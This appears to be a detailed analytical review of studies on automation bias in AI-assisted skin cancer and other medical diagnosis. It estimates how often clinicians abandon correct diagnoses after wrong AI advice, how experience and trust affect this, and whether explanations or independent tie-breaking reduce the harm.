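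A finding that novices and experts both lost accuracy therefore doesn't show that they are equally easy to mislead. Tschandl and colleagues report the loss but not *g*. If their readers' unaided accuracy was close to the 63.6% in the first experiment, a loss of 6.3 points would mean that they gave way about one time in ten. This is a rough guess, because it divides a median loss by an average accuracy from a different experiment.

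### A study that supplies every term

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reported enough detail to supply every value in the formula. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association, with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist judged 24 lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw where the AI had placed its marker, and could then move the slider again. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

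| Term | Cases | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, first answer right | 3,422 of 5,352 | 64% |
| *r*, advice right when the first answer was wrong | 1,384 of 1,930 | 72% |
| *u*, reader then adopted it | 139 of 1,384 | 10% |
| *w*, advice wrong when the first answer was right | 569 of 3,422 | 17% |
| *g*, reader then gave way | 82 of 569 | 14% |

The formula gives 0.36 × 0.72 × 0.10 − 0.64 × 0.17 × 0.14, a net gain of about one percentage point, which matches the improvement Küper and colleagues report. The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI, passing up 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. They also gave up 82 right answers.

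On the five lesions with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 51% to 44%. This 7-point loss is close to the median loss that Tschandl and colleagues found. The five lesions happened to be harder than the other 19, on which unaided accuracy was 67%. People may accept wrong advice more readily on hard cases, so 14% could be too high for lesions of ordinary difficulty.

The comparison between *u* and *g* is more worrying. When the AI contradicted them, the dermatologists followed it in 14% of cases where it was wrong and 10% of cases where it was right. Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring, which counted any answer in the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from a correct "probably malignant" to "unsure" therefore counted as following wrong advice, while one who started out wrong had to reach the correct side of the slider to count as following right advice.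 Measured by how far they moved towards the AI's marker, the dermatologists relied very slightly more on correct advice. Neither measure suggests that they were good at telling right advice from wrong.

The slider also misses some of the AI's influence. Someone who moves it from 95 to 65 on a malignant lesion has lost a lot of confidence but still counts as having resisted the wrong advice.

### Similar experiments with different measures

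Two other experiments with planted errors are often cited as evidence about experience, though neither measured giving way.

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet too long. Participants assessed six images alone and then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers did not warn them that the AI could make mistakes. Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 46%.

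These rates of agreement include both people who would have misjudged the wound without help and people who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice. Kücking and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for each person's score on the six unaided images. After the adjustment, trained participants still agreed with wrong advice less often, by about 12 percentage points. But six images measure skill poorly, so some of the remaining difference may be due to skill that the test didn't detect.

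In the second experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the AI was simulated, its first ten suggestions were all correct to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

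The review says that accuracy "fell" to these levels from about 80%, but a table in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* shows that the 80% is the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, not their accuracy before advice. Good advice may have raised that figure. The gap of 37 to 60 points therefore combines any benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and the harm alone could be much smaller.

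| Study | Clinicians | Wrong advice | What the wrong advice did | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | 155 readers of all levels | 2 of 17 images altered | Median loss of 6.3 points | Not reported |
| Micocci and colleagues | 50 general practitioners | 2 of 10 | Accuracy fell from 46% to 22% | At least 52% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Accuracy fell from 51% to 44% | 14% |
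| Kücking and colleagues | 210 nurses and physicians | 3 of 6 | 46% agreement without wound training, 29% with it | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46% correct, by experience | Not measured |

Specialist training probably explains some of the gap between the 52% for general practitioners and the 14% for dermatologists. But the two studies also used different lesions, answer formats and descriptions of the AI, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training alone. No study in the table gave generalists and specialists the same wrong advice and counted how many right answers each group gave up.

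Studies that count how often people abandon a correct answer after wrong advice can seem to differ more than they do, because their percentages may be shares of different sets of cases. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI help. The researchers put the rate at which faulty AI advice overturned a correct first assessment at about 7%, and cite a range of 6% to 11% from earlier research in other medical fields. The 82 such reversals in Küper and colleagues' data are 14% of the cases in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, but only 1.5% of all decisions.

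### Does experience protect?

Most of the evidence suggests that experienced clinicians are harder to mislead. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many cases right as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, although radiologists at all three experience levels scored about 80% when it was right. Dratsch and colleagues still found automation bias at all three levels.

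Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers had called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This seems to contradict the claim that AI misleads clinicians at every level of expertise, but neither these 30 expert readings nor the 14 dermoscopists are enough to settle whether experts are immune.

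Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists with more years in the field abandoned fewer correct answers after receiving wrong advice. They describe this as contradicting Tschandl and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible. Tschandl's team found that faulty advice can harm every group, which can be true even if it harms experienced people less often.

Experienced people may resist bad advice because they are better at spotting it, or because they pay less attention to any advice. The second explanation fits dermatologists better. Their years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, either before or after the AI's advice, but the more experienced ones trusted the system less and accepted fewer of its correct suggestions. Resisting advice in general makes an expert safer when the software is wrong, but it also reduces the benefit when the software is right.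 The overall benefit was similar for both career stages. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained 0.7 percentage points and the others gained 1.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The benefit of wound-care training looks more like real skill than a habit of rejecting AI advice. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, covers 223 physicians and nurses doing the same task, so it probably draws on many of the same participants. Across right and wrong advice combined, relevant qualifications, longer work experience and a high unaided score were each associated with more correct decisions. If qualified people had simply rejected whatever the AI recommended, their errors when it was right would have offset their gains when it was wrong.

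But the quality of the advice had a bigger effect than any of these. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, compared with 2.4 for a high unaided score and 1.9 for longer experience. An odds ratio of ten would raise accuracy from, say, 45% to 89%. The paper's summary wrongly suggests that it means ten times as many correct decisions. Even so, the effect is large enough that a well-trained nurse with a wrong recommendation would usually do worse than an untrained one with a correct recommendation.

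### Trust and vulnerability

Tschandl and colleagues argue that readers must trust AI to benefit from it, and that this trust also leaves them exposed when the AI fails. They inferred this link from readers doing better with good advice and worse with bad advice, and did not measure trust. The same pattern would appear if some readers accounted for most of the gains and others for most of the losses.

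The claim does hold for a reader who cannot tell good advice from bad. Such a reader follows contradicting advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, so *u* and *g* are the same number, *t*. Suppose the software is right in a share *s* of cases and its mistakes are independent of the reader's. Then *r* is *s*, *w* is 1 − *s*, and the formula shrinks to:

net gain = *t* × (*s* − *a*)

In this model, trust multiplies the difference in accuracy between the software and the reader. A novice who is right half the time and follows contradicting advice 60% of the time gains 18 percentage points from software that is 80% accurate. If the software's accuracy drops to 30% on an unfamiliar kind of lesion, the novice loses 12 points. Trusting the software less would reduce the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

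A reader who can check the advice against the image can avoid this trade-off, because *u* can then be high while *g* stays low. The link between trust and vulnerability therefore has to be measured, and its strength may differ between people and tasks.

The best direct evidence comes from Küper and colleagues, who asked the dermatologists how much they trusted the system. As the claim predicts, those who trusted it more followed more of its good advice and also abandoned more correct answers when its advice was bad. But the relation was weak. The paper states that trust explained 24% of the variation in accepting good advice and 21% of the variation in resisting bad advice, but these figures appear to be errors, because the reported test statistics correspond to about 6% and 4%. The dermatologists also answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI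 because they had just noticed themselves following it.

The wound experiments fit the claim less directly. Kücking and colleagues found in 2024 that people who thought the system more useful agreed with more of its wrong recommendations. In the 2026 paper, trust had no significant effect on accuracy. This doesn't rule out a link, because the same result would be expected if people who trusted the system gained accuracy when it was right and lost about as much when it was wrong.

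Some evidence suggests that doctors can resist bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice. The resilient general practitioners in the London pilot did about as well as their colleagues when the AI was right. But there were only five of them, and a study that small could detect only a very large difference.

Clinicians' trust in AI may also be different in practice than in these experiments. The AI systems in the experiments made many mistakes, with up to half of all recommendations wrong in the wound study, and Küper and colleagues told participants to expect errors. A doctor who has used a good product for a year may have seen very few errors. The radiologists in the mammography study saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and then did very badly when the advice was wrong. The study had no group without those ten cases, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

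Micocci and colleagues conclude that AI tools are better suited to clinicians who already know some dermatology. Limiting the tools to these clinicians would keep them from the people who are easiest to mislead, but those people also have the most to gain. In the simple model, an expert who is as accurate as the software gains nothing from it, however much they trust it. The novice with 60% trust gains as long as the software is right more than half the time. The case for restricting AI to experts is therefore strongest for the kinds of lesion on which the software is less accurate than a novice, or where one missed cancer outweighs many corrected mistakes.

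## Real AI errors and trials with patients

Researchers can plant an error on any lesion, including one that most dermatologists would recognize at a glance. A natural AI error comes from something in the case itself, such as a melanoma that looks like a mole, so the wrong label is usually plausible and the clinician may find the case hard too. In most of the planted-error experiments, at least a fifth of the advice was wrong. Natural errors should be rarer than that if the software is good and the images resemble its training data.

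These differences have opposing effects. A plausible mistake is harder to spot, and people have less reason to keep checking when mistakes are rare. But on a hard case, the clinician is less likely to have a right answer to abandon for the AI's wrong one.

### Twelve dermatologists and a network's own mistakes

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful count of how clinicians respond to real AI errors. Twelve board-certified dermatologists from nine German university hospitals each classified 100 dermoscopic images, half of them melanomas and half moles. No two dermatologists saw the same image, so the study used 1,200 in all, and a biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. The dermatologists later saw their images again, along with their first answer, a neural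 network's classification and its confidence score. They knew that the network was about 80% accurate.

Sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, while specificity barely moved, from 70.6% to 72.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. The team also reported what happened for each combination of right and wrong answers:

| First answer and network's verdict | Share of images | How often the dermatologist switched |
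|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% |
| Dermatologist wrong, network right | 27% | 46% |
| Dermatologist right, network wrong | 10% | 39% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% |

In 27% of answers, the dermatologists were initially wrong and the network was right. They corrected 46% of these, or about 12 answers in every 100. In another 10%, they were initially right and the network was wrong, and they gave up 39% of these, or about 4 in every 100. The net gain of 8.5 percentage points almost exactly matches the improvement in accuracy. They gained much more than they lost because the network was right in nearly three quarters of the disagreements.

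Maron and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust the network, but their figures give this little support. The dermatologists followed the network only slightly more often when it was right (46%, 95% confidence interval 33.1 to 58.4) than when it was wrong (39%, interval 23.2 to 55.6), and the difference could easily be chance. If they had followed it in 43% of disagreements regardless of whether it was right, they would still have gained about 7 points.

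The network's confidence gave the dermatologists a clue about whether their own answers were wrong. It averaged 65% when the network contradicted a wrong answer and 33% when it contradicted a right one. The dermatologists switched more often when the figure was high, but they could have used it much more. Readers in the planted-error experiment by Tschandl and colleagues had no such clue.

The 39% rate of giving way is well above the 14% that Küper and colleagues found among dermatologists who received planted errors. This doesn't prove that natural errors are more persuasive, because Küper's participants moved a slider while Maron's chose between two diagnoses. The 39% also rests on only about ten images per dermatologist, and the 12 dermatologists were co-authors of the paper. No trainees took part, so the study can't show whether less experienced doctors would have given way more often.

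Agreement from the network could also mislead the dermatologists. When both were wrong, the dermatologists' average confidence rose from 62% to 70% after they saw the network's answer, even though the network's confidence was just 36%. The accuracy figures don't show this effect because the dermatologists' answer was wrong both before and after. It could matter a good deal in a clinic, because a doctor who is more confident that a melanoma is a mole has less reason to take a biopsy or ask a colleague.

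### Cases that both people and AI get wrong

In Maron and colleagues' data, the dermatologists' first answers were right on about 67% of the images that the network classified correctly and 56% of those it got wrong. The dermatologists were therefore somewhat more likely to err on images that the network also got wrong.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for much harder images. They trained five types of neural network on a public collection of dermoscopic images and found 823 that all five got wrong. Random errors would have produced between zero and three such images. Without AI advice, six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

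The dermatologists were right 66.2% of the time on the easy images and 29.6% on the difficult ones. The majority diagnosis was right for nine of the ten easy melanomas but only 53% of the difficult ones. The majority correctly identified none of the difficult basal cell carcinomas. The dermatologists also agreed with one another less often on the difficult images.

Image quality can't explain most of the drop, though Cino and colleagues name it as a main cause. The dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or poor to diagnose. Even if all 18 were in the difficult group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. Wrong labels are also unlikely to explain the drop, because pathology had confirmed nearly all of the difficult images whose source the team could trace. Some lesions probably look like other types of lesion.

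The contrast is larger than a clinician would see in practice, because the team compared images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right. A single product also makes mistakes that other networks and many doctors would not make.

Still, the overlap limits how much harm wrong advice can do. An expert who is right on 30% of such cases can lose at most 30 percentage points to bad advice, compared with 66 on the easy ones. But AI is poor at catching the expert's mistakes on these lesions, since it tends to fail on them too. A second AI system might not help much either, given that five types of network failed on the same images.

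### Rare and atypical lesions

Public image collections contain mostly common lesions, so software that does well on them may struggle with unusual ones. Anriot and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, compared three AI systems with 652 physicians. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the 1,117 cases deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions, and kept the uneven picture quality of routine practice. Each case came with the patient's details, the history of the lesion, and both an ordinary and a dermoscopic photograph. The main measure was how often each reader or system chose the right one of nine diagnostic categories:

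| Reader or system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The image-only version of PanDerm did about as well as physicians with three to ten years' experience. It had scored 81% on the pigmented lesions in its own team's reader study, though that test had seven categories and isn't directly comparable. The physicians in the new study never saw the AI's answers, so it doesn't show how often they would have deferred to them. Still, on cases like these, a beginner who follows the software will usually do better, while an expert who follows it without being able to tell good advice from bad would do slightly worse.

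PanDerm was better than the physicians at separating benign from malignant lesions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 compared with 0.65, but the number of cancers it would miss is worrying. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the model's specificity was 94%, so its sensitivity must have been about 70%. At that setting, it would have classified about three in ten malignant lesions as benign. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity. Lowering the model's threshold would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms.

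McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the researchers as saying that the cancers PanDerm missed seemed to be mostly on the hands and feet. They suspect that public training collections contain too few melanomas from these sites. Unlike randomly planted errors, such a weakness would repeatedly affect patients with the same sort of lesion. A novice who has seen few such melanomas would also struggle to notice it.

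The extra photographs and patient data should have helped but made PanDerm less accurate. The researchers think this is probably because the clinical photographs in the test were taken from further away than the close-ups in its training data. If so, a clinic could cause natural errors without anyone noticing by photographing patients differently.

### Interns and residents in Seoul

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han et al., 2022) reports a randomized trial of 576 patients at a large hospital in South Korea. Each patient had a lesion that they or a doctor thought might be cancer. Four dermatology residents and four interns with no specialist training in dermatology examined 281 patients without AI and 295 with it.

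The trainees took a history, examined and photographed the patient, and recorded up to three diagnoses. In the AI group, they then uploaded their photographs, saw five suggested diagnoses and a malignancy score, and could revise their own list. Their leading diagnosis was right for 53.9% of patients in the AI group and 43.8% of patients diagnosed without AI.

Nearly all of the benefit went to the interns. Kim's (2022) doctoral thesis on the same trial, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, gives the figures before and after advice, which differ slightly from the published ones.

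| Trainees | Group without AI | AI group, before advice | AI group, after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 29.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Dermatology residents | 56.6% | 50.3% | 51.7% |

The algorithm alone was right on 49.2% of the AI group's patients. The residents were already about as accurate, so they had little to gain on average, while the interns were almost 20 percentage points behind. The reader studies showed the same pattern.

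The interns gained 23 points. If the algorithm was about as accurate on their patients as on the residents', that is more than they could have gained by always copying its top suggestion. One of the algorithm's top three suggestions was right for 72.9% of patients, and the interns may have used what they had learned from the patient to choose among them, which would be skill at using advice. The gains varied widely, though. One resident's accuracy fell by 5.3 points and one intern's rose by 41.4, and with only eight trainees, a single unusual person can move a group's average.

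Han and colleagues reported that the accuracy of the trainees' leading diagnosis in the trial dropped by 12.2% when none of the algorithm's top three diagnoses was right. The algorithm made this error for about 80 of the 295 patients. One reason is that the patients had 30 conditions that were not in the algorithm's training data, so it could not identify them.

Cino and colleagues object that doctors may do worse on cases the AI gets wrong simply because those cases are hard. Whether this explains the drop depends on the baseline, which isn't stated in the trial's abstract. If the baseline was the trainees' own first answers, the patients were the same before and after, so difficulty can't explain the drop. The trainees would then have lost a net total of about ten correct diagnoses among those 80 patients. If the team compared these patients with others, difficulty could still explain the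 drop.

AI's benefit for detecting cancer is also less certain than its benefit for naming the lesion. Kim counted a cancer as detected if any of the trainee's three diagnoses was malignant. Sensitivity was 84.2% with AI and 75.6% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial included only eight melanomas.

### Twelve right diagnoses given up

An earlier Korean study controlled better for the effect of looking twice. In *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022), 11 dermatology residents and seven interns examined 285 patients at two hospitals. Trainees in the AI group saw the algorithm's suggestions before giving a second diagnosis, while those in the control group just looked at their photographs again.

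The share of leading diagnoses that were correct rose from 46.5% to 58.3% in the AI group and from 46.1% to 51.8% in the control group. The control group's improvement could be due to chance, but if it was real, a second look would account for almost half of the AI group's gain. The two groups' final results did not differ significantly.

The study was also not properly randomized. The team assigned patients by odd or even ID number, which lets staff know the group in advance, and the AI group had more of the least experienced doctors. Kim and colleagues reported the main results for interns and residents together, so those results don't show whether interns or residents gained more.

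The paper reports that trainees in the AI group changed 41 of their 144 leading diagnoses. Of the new diagnoses, 29 were right and 12 were wrong. The total number of right diagnoses rose by only 17, from 67 to 84, so all 12 wrong revisions must have replaced a right answer, which the paper does not point out.

The trainees therefore abandoned 12 of their 67 correct diagnoses, or 18%, in a study that reported a clear improvement. The algorithm's suggestions probably prompted most of these changes, but the team did not report how many of the 12 new diagnoses were ones the algorithm had suggested. The 18% is a share of all correct first diagnoses, including many that the algorithm agreed with, so the rate of giving way to wrong advice would be higher.

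The algorithm was weak at detecting cancer. Its leading suggestion was malignant for only 12 of the 23 patients in the AI group who had cancer, probably because its training data contained so many harmless lesions. The trainees' leading diagnosis was malignant for 18 of the 23 before the advice and 17 afterwards, when they also raised seven fewer false alarms. These numbers are too small to show that the advice made trainees miss cancers, but they do show that accuracy can rise by 12 points without any improvement in detecting cancer.

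### Dermatologists with their own patients

The Korean studies tested trainees. Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*, followed 22 dermatologists who picked out 228 suspicious lesions while screening patients at two centres. Of these, 38 turned out to be melanomas and 190 moles. For each lesion, the dermatologist estimated the probability of cancer and chose whether to remove it, monitor it or do nothing, then saw a commercial neural network's score and could revise both the estimate and the choice.

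With help from a convolutional neural network, dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 100%, and their specificity from 72.1% to 83.7%. They chose to remove 84 moles instead of 104. The least experienced dermatologists improved most, and Healio's *Convolutional neural networks increase dermatologists' diagnostic accuracy of skin cancer* (2023) specifically mentions those with under five years of experience.

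The main results don't separate out the lesions the network got wrong. But the dermatologists ended up classifying every melanoma as malignant, so none of them can have abandoned a correct melanoma diagnosis. This is the most encouraging result on wrong advice from any clinical study, but it isn't strong evidence that dermatologists resist such advice, because there were only 38 melanomas and the network may have missed very few of them. The dermatologists might also have abandoned some correct diagnoses of moles, since the rise in specificity is only a net gain.

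The network scored only lesions that a dermatologist had already found suspicious, so it could neither help nor mislead anyone about a melanoma that the dermatologist had passed over. The study therefore leaves out omission errors in which a doctor relaxes because the software has raised no alert.

Krakowski and colleagues describe a Swiss study by Jahn and colleagues in which seven dermatologists examined 114 patients at high risk of melanoma and assessed 1,204 lesions. Two AI tools then scored every mole of at least three millimetres and any smaller one that looked suspicious, and the dermatologists could change their diagnoses. The study was closer to ordinary screening, where most moles are harmless.

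But the study can't give a reliable count of how often the dermatologists deferred to the tools, because when there was no pathology result, a diagnosis counted as correct if the dermatologist and both tools agreed. This also hides errors that all three made without influencing each other, which the work on difficult images suggests are more common than chance would predict.

### What patients add

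A doctor who meets the patient can feel the lesion and ask about its history, which gives them evidence that a photograph doesn't contain. Kim cites earlier research on 43 kinds of skin tumour in which an algorithm was right 49.5% of the time. Dermatologists who saw only the photographs scored 37.7%, while the doctors who had examined the patients scored 68.1%. Reader studies therefore probably exaggerate how much AI can add for specialists. They may also exaggerate how easily it misleads them, since examining the patient gives a doctor other grounds for rejecting a wrong label.

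The studies with real patients differed in how much harm a wrong decision could do. The dermatologists in the study by Winkler and colleagues were deciding whether to cut out a lesion. In the Korean studies, an attending dermatologist also examined each patient and recorded a separate diagnosis, so a trainee who followed the algorithm's advice probably did the patient little harm. The trainees may have known this and been more willing to experiment with the advice than a doctor working alone.

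The clinicians necessarily knew whether they were using AI. Doctors who know that researchers are evaluating a new tool may examine patients more carefully, or pay more attention to the tool, than they would a year later. This could make them less likely to follow wrong advice, because careful examination catches more errors, or more likely, because doctors who pay more attention to the tool follow more of its suggestions.

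These studies include few experts. In the two Korean studies, only trainees received AI advice. In the study by Winkler and colleagues, dermatologists with more than five years of experience examined 54 of the 228 lesions. Larger trials don't necessarily test clinicians. The Hospitalist describes the SPOT-study, a Dutch team's randomized trial with roughly 226,000 adults, which concerns a phone app that members of the public use to check their own skin. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a systematic review, covers 11 eligible studies, only one of which reported how dermatologists performed with AI assistance.

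Missed melanomas, the errors that matter most, are even rarer. In the study by Winkler and colleagues, about one suspicious lesion in six was a melanoma. If a good system missed 5% of melanomas, a study of that size would contain about two misses. To get 50, researchers would need around 1,000 melanomas and 6,000 suspicious lesions. With the same mix of doctors, those with more than five years' experience would see only about 12 of the 50. The doctors would probably find most of the missed lesions difficult too, so there would be even fewer cases in which they started with the right diagnosis and the system could mislead them. It is therefore much easier to study how experts respond to a missed melanoma by planting the error than by waiting for one to occur.

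## Ways of presenting advice that might limit the harm

A useful countermeasure has to help readers tell right advice from wrong, not just make them more reluctant to follow any advice. In the earlier formula, it has to lower *g* (giving way to wrong advice) without lowering *u* (adopting right advice) as much.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people tell a signal from noise. They convert each rate into a *z*-score (its position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero) and calculate two numbers:

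discrimination = z(*u*) − z(*g*)

bias = −½ × [z(*u*) + z(*g*)]

Discrimination is zero for a doctor who follows right and wrong advice equally often. Bias is positive for a doctor who tends to reject advice and negative for one who tends to accept it. If a warning about software errors makes doctors reject more of both the right and the wrong advice, it raises their bias but may not improve their discrimination.

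A reader who followed 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice would have a discrimination of about 1.7. The dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues followed 46% of right advice and 39% of wrong advice, a discrimination of about 0.2. Those in the experiment by Küper and colleagues were slightly below zero. Berger and colleagues analysed ten sets of data on tasks that included skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. When the AI contradicted people, they followed 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of roughly 0.4.

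### Explaining the diagnosis

A label such as "melanoma" on its own gives a doctor nothing to check. If the advice also points to grey patterns at one edge of the lesion, the doctor can look there and has a reason to reject the diagnosis if nothing grey is visible.

*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, covers 26 papers that used explanations in AI tools for skin cancer. Most relied on pictures, often heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network's output. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, argue that such pictures can mislead. A heatmap marks an area without giving a reason, so a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there may assume the network detected it too. The dermatologists who advised the team also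 found that heatmaps obscured the lesion.

As an alternative, the team trained a network to detect diagnostic features that fourteen dermatologists had marked on 3,611 images of melanomas and moles. The network classifies a lesion as melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and the screen names those features and outlines them on the image.

In the test, 116 clinicians each diagnosed about 15 lesions in three rounds: alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with the explanation as well.

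| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all lesions | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by 18%. The further gain in accuracy was less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

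The explanations showed no sign of protecting clinicians against wrong advice. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the explanations may have made errors considerably more persuasive or very slightly less. The AI was about 80% accurate, so each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses. The agreement rates of 63% and 67.9% also include clinicians who would have made the same mistake alone, so they don't measure how often wrong advice misled clinicians. But the same clinicians judged the same lesions in both rounds, so the change between rounds is still informative.

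The explanation round always came last, so confidence could have risen partly because people feel surer about pictures they have seen before. This order also makes the lack of a clear gain in accuracy more telling, because a third look should, if anything, have helped.

In the third round, clinicians also saw how certain the AI was, in figures the team had adjusted to match how often it was right. Low figures should have made clinicians more cautious, but they trusted uncertain diagnoses as much as certain ones, at 6.96 and 6.95 on a ten-point scale. In the study by Maron and colleagues, by contrast, dermatologists switched more often when the network's confidence was high. Such figures may affect which diagnosis people choose even if they don't affect the trust people report.

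A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis and at least two weeks later with an explanation added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The researchers suggest that the new version helped because the AI was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident in, while the earlier version listed them all. Practice may also explain the improvement, since the dermatologists saw the same images in the same order both times.

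Because the dermatologists never diagnosed the images without AI, the follow-up can't show how many gave up a correct diagnosis. The team did track their eyes, and with the plain AI they made an average of 14.2 fixations (brief rests of the gaze on one point) when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 19.6 when it didn't. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the software, which is reassuring, but the team sorted the cases by final diagnosis. A dermatologist who quickly deferred to a wrong label would therefore count as agreeing, which puts the people of most interest here in the group that looked less.

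### Keeping the advice out of sight

One way to keep people from giving way to an AI's advice is not to show it to them. Berger and colleagues tested a rule that does this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's output, breaks the tie.

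Suppose both people are right in a share *a* of cases, the software is right in a share *s*, and their mistakes are independent. The accuracy of the rule is then:

accuracy = *a* × *s* + *a*² × (1 − *s*) + *a* × (1 − *a*) × *s*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the AI is right, the first person is wrong, and the tiebreaker sides with the AI. Two doctors who are right 70% of the time and software that is right 80% of the time would together reach 82.6%, better than any of them alone.

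The rule replaces a doctor's judgment of the advice with a second doctor's judgment of the lesion. In this model, *u* becomes the second doctor's accuracy and *g* becomes that doctor's error rate. The rule helps a lot when the advice is right, since doctors often ignore right advice, but it can do worse than showing a doctor the advice when the software is wrong. If the AI were always wrong, the accuracy of the two doctors in the example would drop from 70% to 49%. A doctor of the same skill who saw the wrong advice and gave way 14% of the time, the rate Küper and colleagues found, would drop only to 60%.

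The data show the same weakness. When the AI was wrong, the rule was 12 percentage points less accurate than showing people the advice, though it was 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 4.5 points more accurate on average across the ten datasets. Tiebreakers confirmed 71% of the AI's right answers but rejected only 47% of its wrong ones, while people who saw wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time. Tiebreakers probably missed so many errors because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. On these figures, the rule is more accurate than showing advice as long as the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases, and in the ten datasets it was right in 77%.

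Two of the datasets involve dermatologists. In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, 37 dermatologists judged from photographs whether 24 lesions needed a biopsy. Berger and colleagues used the 20 whose advice was labeled as coming from an AI and left out those whose advice was labeled as coming from other dermatologists. The AI was 83% accurate. The rule scored 4.7 points higher than advice, but the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 12.1, so this result alone is weak evidence. In data from a 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the rule's advantage was 3.3 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 5.7, and it was about as large against advice that came with explanations.

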